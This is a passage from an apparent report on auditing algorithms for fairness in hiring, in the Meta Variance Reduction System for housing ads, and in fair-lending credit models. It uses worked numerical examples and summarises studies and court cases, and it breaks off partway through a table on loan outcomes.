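When many employers buy from the same vendor, a person who does badly on its assessment may be screened out repeatedly. pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, and 42 of its models served more than one employer.

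Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations. If the four decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have got none. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got none, although only 522 people applied for exactly ten. In the data from Kline and colleagues, where employers did not use a common assessment, about as many applicants were rejected by every employer as independent decisions would produce.

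The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 of them, but people can apply for only so many jobs. When the simulation limited applicants to positions connected to those they had sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

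### From the shortlist to the hire

A recommendation from pymetrics only sent an applicant on to a recruiter or manager. The company's fairness rule did not cover what happened next, and other research suggests that making a shortlist fairer can change who gets the job much less than it changes who is shortlisted.

In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) studied a stricter rule than four-fifths, one that requires equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist. They used records of about 799,000 applicants to eight American technology companies to model how recruiters and hiring managers made decisions. They then simulated the rule for jobs where women were a minority of applicants.

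| | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All such jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical jobs | 23% | 50% | 36% |

The share of women fell in this simulation because the managers' judgements partly agreed with the algorithm's, not because the managers were biased against women. For example, an algorithm might shortlist the best 100 men and the best 100 women from 700 men and 300 women of equal average ability. If a manager ranks people exactly as the algorithm does and hires the top 20, about 14 will be men and 6 will be women. The manager would have hired the same 20 people without the rule, because all of them would have made an ordinary shortlist of 200. The women added by the rule rank too low to be hired. If the manager's ranking is unrelated to the algorithm's, the women on the shortlist are as likely to be hired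 as the men, so about half of those hired will be women.

The estimated correlation between the two sets of judgements averaged 0.43. It was higher in finance (0.49) and engineering (0.45) than in legal and public relations jobs (0.35), perhaps because technical skills are easier to judge from a résumé. Equal shortlists therefore tend to achieve less in some of the fields with the smallest shares of women.

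Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose choosing a shortlist on which the men and women would appeal about equally to the manager. In their simulations, this rule led to more women being hired than any other they tried, with little loss of quality, although they had to invent the quality data because the companies' records did not include job performance. Demographic parity slightly reduced the number of women hired, because recruiters at these companies had been shortlisting women at a higher rate than men and the constraint removed that advantage.

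The proposal could have less effect if managers react to a balanced shortlist by doubting the women on it, a possibility the simulations leave out. Its separate cut-offs for men and women may also fall under Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores.

People who choose from a ranked list can add their own biases. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues asked 142 online workers in Europe to shortlist invented candidates for ten jobs. Half of the candidates had European names and half had non-European ones, and the researchers made the two groups equally qualified. When the list ranked candidates by fitness for the job, both groups were about equally visible, but non-European candidates were still 12% less likely to make the shortlist. A ranking that favoured European candidates increased the gap to 22%. A ranking that favoured non-European candidates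 to the same degree reduced the gap to 1%, but did not give them an advantage.

Participants relied more on the order of the list when candidates varied widely in quality. In those conditions, the ranking that favoured Europeans produced a gap of 41%, compared with 4% where participants relied less on the order. A fairer ranking can therefore help a great deal when people rely on the order, but it makes little difference when they read the whole list.

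The disadvantage was concentrated among people who appeared to be recent migrants. They had a 12% chance of being selected, compared with 18% for people with a non-European name but European schools and employers, and 17% for Europeans. Wording may explain part of the difference, because the apparent migrants' profiles used less common terms for the same experience, and raters who could not see names or organisations also scored them slightly lower. The participants were not professional recruiters, so the exact percentages may not apply to real hiring.

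*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines real decisions at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and send shortlists to employers. The audit covered about 497,000 records. The paper describes no fairness constraint in this system. Staff could filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded when they did.

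Overall, women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gaps appeared when Galdón-Clavell divided the jobs by pay and hours.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
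| Paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

As with pymetrics, acceptable overall figures hid unequal access to particular jobs, in this case better-paid and full-time ones. The records do not include candidates' skills or experience, and they don't show which effects came from the platform and which from the staff who used it. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while shortlisting became rarer for everyone, so an audit of either year would have been a poor guide to the other.

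### How the law shapes the test

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires annual bias audits of automated tools used in employment decisions. Official guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues say the guidance's worked example appears to pool all of it. A vendor with pymetrics's record could report the pooled ratio of 0.90 without mentioning the 82 positions.

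Wright and colleagues, cited by Galdón-Clavell, checked 391 employers and found that only 5% had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96% showed impact ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because employers have considerable discretion to decide whether the law covers them, and those with poor results have more reason to decide that it doesn't.

Legal standards can also discourage a vendor from testing more than it has to. Wilson and colleagues report that pymetrics was interested in examining combinations of race and gender, which regulators did not recognise. If the company had released a less accurate model to treat Black women more fairly, it might have faced a legal challenge for going beyond the required standard.

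The US federal government's commitment to the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. The rule rests on the disparate impact doctrine, and a 2025 executive order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", put disparate impact liability under scrutiny. The order's effect on employment policy was still unclear when Bommasani and colleagues published their study in June 2026. The European Union's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk, but according to Galdón-Clavell, a May 2026 agreement postponed the compliance deadline for such systems to 2 December 2027.

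Applicants can also sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a proposed class action filed in 2023, job seekers allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against Black people, women and people over 40. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the recent additions to the case to proceed. She ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software rejects people with disabilities by using proxies such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure to add it.

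Workday denies the allegations. It says its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits, and that it tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups. The pymetrics records show why neither assurance rules out discrimination, since those models also ignored race and had passed a fairness test before release. The June ruling decided only which claims can continue, not whether Workday's software discriminates.

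## Meta's system for balancing who sees housing ads

Hiring software can only assess people who apply, and many people first learn about a job or a flat from an ad. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses an automated auction to choose which users see each ad. In 2022 the US Justice Department accused the company of discriminating in how it distributed housing ads. To settle the case, Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS), a fairness constraint that works while an ad is running. An outside test found that the VRS makes the audience for housing ads more balanced but reduces the number of people they reach for the same money.

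### How neutral targeting can produce a skewed audience

When a user scrolls to a space for an ad, the ads aimed at that user compete for it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click a link. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta chooses the bids for them.

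Suppose a landlord bids $10 per click for an ad whose quality score is worth 2 cents. If Meta predicts a 2% chance that one user will click and a 1% chance for another, the ad is worth 22 cents for the first user and 12 cents for the second. If the best competing ad is worth 15 cents for both, only the first user sees the landlord's ad, although the landlord wanted to reach both. If the predictions are lower on average for Black users, the ad will go disproportionately to white users, even though the landlord never mentioned race.

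Competition from other advertisers can also skew who sees an ad. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found that an ad for science and technology careers reached fewer women than men, partly because advertisers compete harder to reach women, which makes showing ads to them more expensive.

Meta had already tried a form of blinding. As Meta's *Special Ad Categories* explains, advertisers of housing, jobs or financial products in the United States cannot choose an age range or a gender, and must target an area with a radius of at least 15 miles. But Meta acknowledges that users' interests and activity can still affect how ads are distributed across demographic groups. Interests and activity work as proxies for demographic traits, and the limits on advertisers do not stop Meta's own predictions from using them.

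### The 2022 settlement

According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that Meta discriminated by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. It also alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on these characteristics. A court approved a settlement on 27 June 2022.

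Meta paid $115,054, the highest civil penalty the Act then allowed. It agreed not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options related to protected characteristics, and to stop using its Special Ad Audience tool for housing ads. That tool found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. Meta had changed the tool after a 2019 settlement with a civil rights group, but an audit cited by Imana and colleagues found that demographic bias persisted.

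The main requirement was the new delivery system. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on numerical targets in January 2023, and the consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's results every four months. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the department's consent.

The VRS covers fewer characteristics than the complaint did. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that the VRS addresses only race and sex, not disability, national origin, or combinations such as race and sex together.

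### How the Variance Reduction System works

The VRS compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. Meta first works out the eligible ratio, which is each group's share of all the ads that the targeted users saw on Meta in the previous 30 days. An impression is one showing of an ad to one user. For a group g:

eligible ratio = impressions received by targeted users in g ÷ impressions received by all targeted users

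The eligible ratio counts ad impressions from every advertiser, so it gives more weight to people who use Facebook more. If a landlord targets 1,000 women who each saw 300 ads that month and 1,000 men who each saw 200, the eligible ratio for women is 60%, although women are half of the audience.

Once the ad is running, Meta calculates the delivery ratio, which is the group's share of this ad's impressions. The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios:

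variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

In Meta's system, "variance" means the share of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the two distributions match, which differs from its meaning in statistics. Here is an invented example for race.

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Hispanic | 15% | 13% | 2 points |
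| White | 55% | 66% | 11 points |
| Other | 10% | 9% | 1 point |

The differences add up to 22 points, and the variance is half of that, or 11%. Moving 11 of every 100 impressions from white users to the other groups would reduce the variance to zero.

Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* that this measure can be read in two ways. If everyone the advertiser targets counts as qualified to see the ad, it resembles equal opportunity. If targeting is only a rough guess at who might be interested, it resembles demographic parity. Either way, the baseline is the audience the advertiser chose. If a landlord advertises only around a mostly white town, the VRS will aim for a mostly white audience.

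Users report their sex, but Meta keeps no record of their race, so it estimates race from surname and ZIP code using US Census statistics, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and the share of the country's Black population living in a certain ZIP code is three times the share of its white population living there. The odds that someone with that surname and ZIP code is Black are 40 × 3 to 60 × 1, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. Meta assigns people to a group when the probability passes 50%, so it would count everyone in this example as Black and misclassify a third of them.

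In the last step, a controller (a model trained by trial and error on past auctions) determines whether to raise the ad's bid for each user. Training rewarded it for each impression that went to an under-served group and penalized it for each one that went to an over-served group. In the landlord's example, multiplying the bid by 1.5 would raise the ad's value for the second user from 12 cents to 17, enough to beat the competing ad. The system can also lower bids for users in over-served groups.

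The controller receives a numerical summary of the user and information about which groups the ad is under-serving, but not the user's race or sex. It can correct the skew only if the summary contains indirect information about race and sex. The VRS therefore depends on proxies, which also helped cause the skew.

### Targets and compliance

The settlement requires only a minimum share of housing ads to have a variance within 10%, and sets another minimum for 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024.

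| Variance limit | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and it had also passed Guidehouse's reviews of late 2023 and early 2024. Guidehouse's figures for summer 2024 matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse did not receive records of individual users, so it tested Meta's methods on artificial data. Raising the threshold for assigning race from 50% to 60% increased the share of larger artificial ads within the 10% limit only from 78.5% to 80.8%. Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and received no information about what advertisers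 paid.

An ad can meet the 10% limit and still almost exclude a small group. Suppose African American users have an eligible ratio of 12% and white users 60%. If the delivery ratios are 2% and 70%, and the other groups' shares do not change, the variance is exactly 10% and the ad passes. African American users then receive one-sixth of the impressions their eligible ratio implies, while white users receive about 1.17 times theirs. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 0.14, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Under the stricter 5% limit, an ad with delivery ratios of 7% and 65% would pass, and the same calculation would give only 0.54.

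Imana and colleagues identify two other gaps. The first is that every ad counts equally towards the targets, however many people see it. To show how much this could matter, they examined about 32,900 American political ads from 2024 that together received 1.3 billion impressions. The 81% target for race would let a platform leave 19% of those ads uncorrected. If it chose them at random, about 19% of the impressions would go uncorrected, but if it chose the largest ads, 78.9% would. The researchers do not claim that Meta does this. They recommend separate targets for small and large ads to prevent it.

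The second gap is that the targets are based on impressions instead of people. If the eligible ratio is 50% for each sex, an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance. Reach, the number of different people who see an ad, would be a better measure of access, since someone who has seen a listing 20 times gains little from seeing it again.

### An outside test

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS by buying pairs of identical ads with the same budget. They declared only one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which Meta says turns the system on. Meta rejects undeclared housing ads, so the researchers instead advertised a hair product that they expected to reach mostly Black women, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

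The researchers uploaded lists of people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta does not report the race of an ad's viewers, but it did report their media market, so the researchers took Black voters from some markets and white voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from their market. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The researchers tested six ads separately for race and sex and ran each test three times, which produced 36 pairs.

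| | Without the VRS | With the VRS |
|---|---|---|
| Race variance (18 pairs) | Above 10% in all 18 | Below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15 |
| Sex variance (18 pairs) | Below 5% in 15 | Lower still in some pairs |

Averaged over all 36 pairs, the VRS reduced reach by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%.

The race result is strong evidence that the system balances impressions. It also suggests that the correction works despite errors in Meta's race estimates, because the researchers measured race from voter records and still found a large improvement. Outsiders cannot see the true eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that used the VRS. This is a weakness, because those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. However, a separate check supports the estimate of 42% Black and 58% white. When Meta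 matched the uploaded lists to real accounts, about 43% of the matched people were Black.

The two ads in a pair went to different people so that they would not compete with each other. A difference within one pair could therefore come from other advertisers' bids that day, so the averages over 36 pairs are more reliable than any single comparison. Most of the ads were not for housing or anything similar, however, and the effect on landlords' costs may be larger or smaller than these averages.

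*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that Meta extended the VRS to job and credit ads in October 2023. The settlement set no targets for these ads, and the VRS seems to have much less effect on them. When the researchers declared the hair product ad as a housing ad, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55% to 60%, compared with 60% to 65% without the VRS. The variance for job and credit ads therefore stayed above 10%. This finding comes from one ad with three repetitions, so it is weaker than the housing result, but it gives job seekers little reason to assume they have the same protection as renters.

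### Levelling down

Levelling down means reaching equality only by making the better-off worse off. Philosophers developed the idea as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Derek Parfit, who named the objection, considered a society in which some people are blind. If inequality is bad in itself, blinding everyone else would be an improvement in one way, even though it would help nobody. Many people find that absurd. Larry Temkin, who defends equality, accepts that the change would be better in one respect but says it would be terrible overall, because equality is only one of the things that matter.

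Temkin's answer does not work for an algorithm that must minimise a gap and has no other measure of how people fare. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that much of the field has adopted "strict egalitarianism by default". Most fairness measures record only the difference between groups, so a developer can satisfy them by making a system perform worse for the better-off group, or for everyone. The authors think this defeats the purpose of fairness rules, which is usually to help people who have been treated badly.

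Courts have faced the same problem. After judges ruled that segregated facilities were unconstitutional, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools instead of integrating them, so the ruling left Black residents without a public pool to use. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court found no violation of equal protection because the closure applied to Black and white residents alike.

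The settlement with Meta also permits levelling down. The table shows invented outcomes for an ad whose eligible ratio is 50% each for Black and white users, assuming each person sees the ad once.

| Outcome | White users reached | Black users reached | Total | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Everyone loses | 380 | 380 | 760 | 0% |
| Levelling down | 400 | 400 | 800 | 0% |
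| Redistribution | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Levelling up | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 0% |

The last four rows score equally well on the compliance targets. Simulations in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (2024), by Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, suggest that the worse rows are a real risk. According to Imana and colleagues, the simulations used simplified models of ad delivery and found that fairness rules risk levelling down unless the platform is limited to solutions that don't reduce the total number of impressions.

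Imana and colleagues looked for the effect in the six pairs of hair product ads. Both groups saw the ad less when the VRS was on in all three pairs that compared men with women, and in one of the three that compared Black and white users. In another pair, one group lost substantial exposure and the other did not gain correspondingly. These results show that Meta could meet the variance limits without giving the under-served group more access. Six small campaigns are not enough to show how often this happens to housing ads, especially as the two ads in each pair faced different competition.

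They also show that the VRS does not account for which group is disadvantaged in society. Without the VRS, the hair product ad went disproportionately to Black users and women, so the correction reduced the number of Black users and women who saw it. The system would likewise show a housing ad to fewer Black renters if the ad appealed more to them than to other renters.

One reply to the levelling-down objection applies particularly to housing, where only one household can rent each flat. If everyone who sees the ad is equally likely to get the flat, a Black renter gets it 40% of the time in the first row of the table and 50% of the time in the levelling-down row. Black users have a better chance of getting the flat even though no more of them see the ad. This reply depends on the landlord choosing fairly among applicants. It is also much weaker for loans or training courses without a fixed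 number of places, where a person who never sees the ad loses an opportunity and nobody else gains it.

A more general reply is to add a minimum level of access to the constraint. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose such minimums as a way to level up, and Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that an ad receive at least as many impressions with the VRS as without it. In the table, a rule that total views must not fall excludes the second and third rows but allows redistribution, in which white users lose 100 views and Black users gain 100. A rule that neither group may lose views leaves only the last row.

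This answers the objection in principle, but someone has to pay to show the ad to the additional 200 people. If the landlord's budget is fixed and every view costs the same, levelling up is impossible unless Meta charges less per view. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could change how it prices these ads so that it shares the cost with advertisers. Currently, Meta meets its legal obligation while landlords and the people who miss their ads bear much of the burden.

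### Splitting the budget

The loss of reach may be avoidable. Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method, splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared this with a single $20 campaign that used the VRS, again in 36 tests. In the vast majority of tests, splitting the budget reached more Black users, white users, men and women, at a lower cost per person.

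The comparison shows that Meta's version of the rule is not the cheapest way to reach people in every group, but not that splitting campaigns would satisfy the settlement. An equal budget does not guarantee equal impressions, since one group may cost more to reach than another, and the published results cover reach and cost but not variance. The test also did not compare the split campaigns with an ordinary campaign without the VRS, so it is unclear whether splitting avoids all or only part of the loss of reach.

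Landlords could not easily split their ad budgets by race or gender themselves, because they rarely know the race of the people they target and Meta does not let housing advertisers choose an audience by gender. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budgets for them, using the same race estimates as the VRS. Advertisers would find this easier to understand than hidden changes to their bids. But it would mean openly running a separate campaign for each race. Even if that helped every group, it would look more like disparate treatment than using a controller that is never given anyone's race.

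### After court oversight

When the Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023, it said that court oversight of Meta would last until 27 June 2026. Meta's public documents do not show whether the VRS has continued since then. Its rules for housing advertisers, updated in May 2026, still restrict targeting by age, gender and location but do not mention the VRS. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a log of changes to its advertising software up to 5 November, lists no change to the special rules for housing ads. That is weak evidence that the VRS is still running, because Meta could change the auction without changing anything advertisers see in that software.

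Another paired test could help show whether housing ads still reach a balanced audience, but researchers would have to adapt the method. Imana and colleagues inferred race from the media markets in Meta's reports, and on 22 June 2026 Meta replaced those markets with a different set of areas. Researchers would first need to rebuild their voter lists around the new boundaries.

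## Credit scoring under fair lending law

American lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for about 50 years. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 applies to mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 applies to every kind of credit. For most of that time lenders have used statistical scores to decide who gets a loan, so they have the longest record of testing such scores for bias.

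Regulators also enforce these laws differently from employment law. The federal employment agency mostly waits for complaints, while financial regulators, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), can examine a bank without suspecting it of wrongdoing, a practice known as supervision. Until recently, examiners looked for both disparate treatment and disparate impact. In July 2026 a CFPB rule removed disparate impact from the ECOA regulations, so most of the evidence on these programmes comes from a system that the federal government has since partly dismantled.

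### How lenders test their models

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations. They interviewed no one from a smaller lender or a state regulator, and people who run compliance programmes have reasons to describe them favourably. The study is therefore better evidence of how the programmes work than of how common each practice is.

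Everyone interviewed at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending unit. Staff first rate the risk of each model, and models that approve or price loans get the closest scrutiny. They then review the inputs. Some lenders keep a red list of forbidden inputs, a yellow list of those that need more analysis, and a green list of those clearly connected to creditworthiness. Staff also run statistical checks for inputs that correlate strongly with a protected attribute and so could act as proxies for it.

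The riskiest models then go through a disparate impact test, which compares groups' approval rates or average scores. Outside mortgage lending, lenders rarely know applicants' race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses, a method Meta also uses.

Regulators never specified which test to use. One lawyer's institution compares the default rates a model predicts for Black and white borrowers with the rates in the institution's past records, and considers the model low risk if it does not widen the gap between the two groups. This resembles the calibration test that the care-management software passed, and has a similar weakness. If Black borrowers defaulted more often partly because earlier lenders charged them more, a model that reproduces the gap will still pass.

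Tests can also miss unequal prices. A common audit uses regression to estimate how strongly price relates to a protected attribute after accounting for legitimate risk factors. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, show that the standard formula for the margin of error is wrong for this purpose because it assumes random variation in prices, while a pricing algorithm always quotes the same price for the same profile. They checked quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers for rating factors that worked as proxies. The standard formula flagged no insurers, while the corrected one found a statistically significant effect at all 34, and at 16 the effect also exceeded the researchers' threshold for size. The data described ZIP codes instead of individual customers, and car insurance is not credit, but the same statistical problem applies to audits of mortgage prices.

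### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

When a model shows a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that is about as useful but has a smaller disparity. Most of those interviewed described a method called drop-one, in which staff remove one input, retrain the model, check its performance and disparity, and repeat for each input. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models with different designs and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the original's.

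The result depends heavily on how much performance the lender is willing to give up. The numbers in the table are invented. AUC, a common measure of performance, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repays above a randomly chosen one who defaults.

| Model | AUC | Loss of performance | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.800 | – | 0.70 |
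| Best drop-one model | 0.798 | 0.25% | 0.74 |
| Best of several thousand, within 1% | 0.793 | 0.9% | 0.81 |
| Best of several thousand, within 2.5% | 0.780 | 2.5% | 0.88 |

A lender that refuses to give up any predictive performance keeps its original model. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that several companies took this position, and one vendor recalled modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another vendor pointed out that lenders let models deteriorate by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining them, and asked why they would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

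Fair lending staff can usually only recommend the alternative model, and an executive can decide to keep the original and accept the legal risk. The law requires lenders to justify disparities with a legitimate business need, not to eliminate them. Much of the work therefore goes into memos that explain to examiners why a disparity remains.

The programmes also leave much untested. According to one engineer, tests of credit models mostly cover race and sex, although the law also protects other characteristics. Companies that sell credit scores to lenders are not subject to the same fair lending obligations. One lawyer's bank often skips statistical testing when a model uses ordinary credit data, because it considers those inputs easy to defend, but gaps between groups in these data can produce large disparities in lending. The interviews do not show how much this work reduced disparities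 or whether it helped more people get loans.

Interviewees said lenders did the work because, as one vendor put it, "they're afraid of regulation." Lenders worried more about examiners than about lawsuits, partly because of how disparate impact cases work. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) explains that in employment law, once an employer has justified a disparity as a business necessity, the plaintiff must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. That could mean training a rival model without the company's data, which the company may withhold as a trade secret. An examiner, by contrast, could ask to see the lender's own search for alternatives.

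### The legal bind

To avoid disparate treatment, a lender generally has to keep race and sex out of its lending decisions, but it needs that information to find or reduce a disparate impact. Many lenders therefore use two teams, one that builds the models without seeing protected attributes and another that holds that data and runs the tests. An engineer told Black and colleagues that when a model failed, the builders learned only that they had to change it, because they were not allowed to see the analysis.

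One bank gave its model builders a tool that reports a model's disparity without revealing anyone's race. The bank limited how often they could use the tool, because a builder who ran it 150 times might be able to infer the demographic information.

Many lenders also avoided training methods that use protected attributes because regulators had not fully approved them. Black and colleagues think the lenders are too cautious about the law. Most interviewees thought newer methods would be necessary to reduce bias in complex models, where drop-one works poorly because the remaining inputs can carry much of the same information as the removed one. Some lenders compromised by using demographic data only to choose among finished models. One engineer's team went further and used adversarial networks, in which two models train against each other, and found them much more effective than drop-one.

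### Blind in use but not in training

A lender can try to reduce unequal outcomes without treating groups differently by training a model with the protected attribute, then hiding that attribute when the model makes decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that such a model can still treat groups differently through proxies.

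Suppose the other inputs x reveal an applicant's sex exactly, so that sex = g(x) for some function g. Any rule f(x, sex) that treats men and women differently can then be rewritten as f(x, g(x)). The new rule appears blind to sex because it doesn't take sex as an input, but it makes the same decisions.

The inputs usually reveal sex only partly, and the model may then treat people arbitrarily. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 invented job applicants. Past employers hired on experience alone, with a cut-off of about ten years. The men average 11 years of experience and the women 5. Women also tend to have longer hair, which never affected hiring. An ordinary model trained on this history uses only experience. It matches 96% of the past decisions and hires women at 26% of the rate for men.

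The researchers then trained a model to equalise hiring rates without using sex as an input. By giving applicants credit for long hair, it hired women at 105% of the men's rate, and its accuracy fell to 74%. In a simplified version, the model hires anyone whose years of experience plus half their hair length in centimetres total at least 14. A man with 7 years of experience and 20 cm of hair scores 17 and is hired. A woman with 12 years and 3 cm scores 13.5 and is rejected, although she would have been hired under the old rule.

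Any rule that equalises hiring must lose some accuracy here, because the women have less experience and the rule has to depart from the past decisions. But Lipton and colleagues prove that if the two groups' selection rates are fixed, no blind model can be more accurate than one that uses an accurate score and a separate cut-off for each group. Separate cut-offs also keep the order within each group, so a woman with 12 years of experience always ranks above a woman with 8. A developer can also set them so that no woman loses a job she would have got without the rule. However, separate cut-offs are the option that most clearly looks like disparate treatment.

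The same thing could happen in lending if a model rewarded a spending habit that is common among women but unrelated to repayment. Lenders' reviews of inputs offer some protection, since a reviewer would question an input like hair length that has no clear connection to repaying a loan. Reviews offer less protection when an input predicts both sex and repayment, because the lender can justify using it while the model gives it extra weight as a proxy for sex.

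### Whether leaving out gender protects women

Removing gender from a credit model can hurt women when they default less often than men with identical files. Suppose a group of applicants with identical files is half women and half men, and 6% of the women and 10% of the men default. A model that excludes gender estimates everyone's risk at 8%. A lender that refuses anyone above 7% will then refuse all the women, though it would approve them if the model included gender. If women instead defaulted more often than men with the same files, removing gender would help them.

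*Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) simulated different legal regimes using public data from an international online lender. In the simulations, banning the use of gender substantially increased gender discrimination and slightly reduced the lender's profits. The data cover one lender's non-mortgage loans, so the result does not show that women would do better everywhere if lenders used gender.

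Other studies suggest that withholding race and gender from an algorithm does not reliably prevent bias. According to Huang and Hooker, Fu and colleagues (2021) found racial and gender bias in algorithms for lending between individuals even though those attributes were not inputs. A blind algorithm can still be less biased than human lenders. In research on small loans by Hu and colleagues (2025), algorithms trained on biased human decisions partly reduced the bias in those decisions, and correcting the training data reduced it further. However, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, cite a model of the mortgage market by Fuster and colleagues (2022) in which machine learning improved predictions and expanded credit overall but could widen the gaps in interest rates between racial groups.

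Parity in approvals can also hide a disadvantage among refused applicants. Fang and colleagues measure how much a refused applicant would have to change, such as by earning more or reducing debt, to be approved. In real mortgage data, refused women needed larger changes than refused men even when the model met standard parity criteria. Training the model to reduce this gap cut it by more than half with modest changes in its predictions. A version that accounted for how one change affects others, such as the effect of income on a debt ratio, cut the gap by over 90% but increased the lender's expected losses.

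### When more loans leave a group worse off

A loan can also damage the borrower who receives it. Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study a simple model in which repaying a loan raises a person's credit score and defaulting lowers it by more. In their illustration with American credit scores, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is:

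75p − 150(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above two-thirds. Lenders usually need a higher probability, because a default can cost them several times what they earn from a repaid loan. If a default costs four times as much, the lender breaks even at p = 80%. Borrowers with p between 67% and 80% would therefore gain on average from loans that a profit-seeking lender would refuse.

A fairness constraint can help by getting loans to these people, but it can also lead a lender to approve applicants who are less than two-thirds likely to repay. In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90% probability of repaying, 20 have 75%, 30 have 40% and 30 have 20%. The lender approves the safest applicants first, and demographic parity requires it to approve this group at the same rate as another group.

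| Rule | Loans | Repaid | Defaults | Average score change across all 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20 | 18 | 2 | +10.5 |
| Parity, other group approved at 40% | 40 | 33 | 7 | +14.3 |
| Parity, other group approved at 70% | 70 | 45 | 25 | −3.8 |

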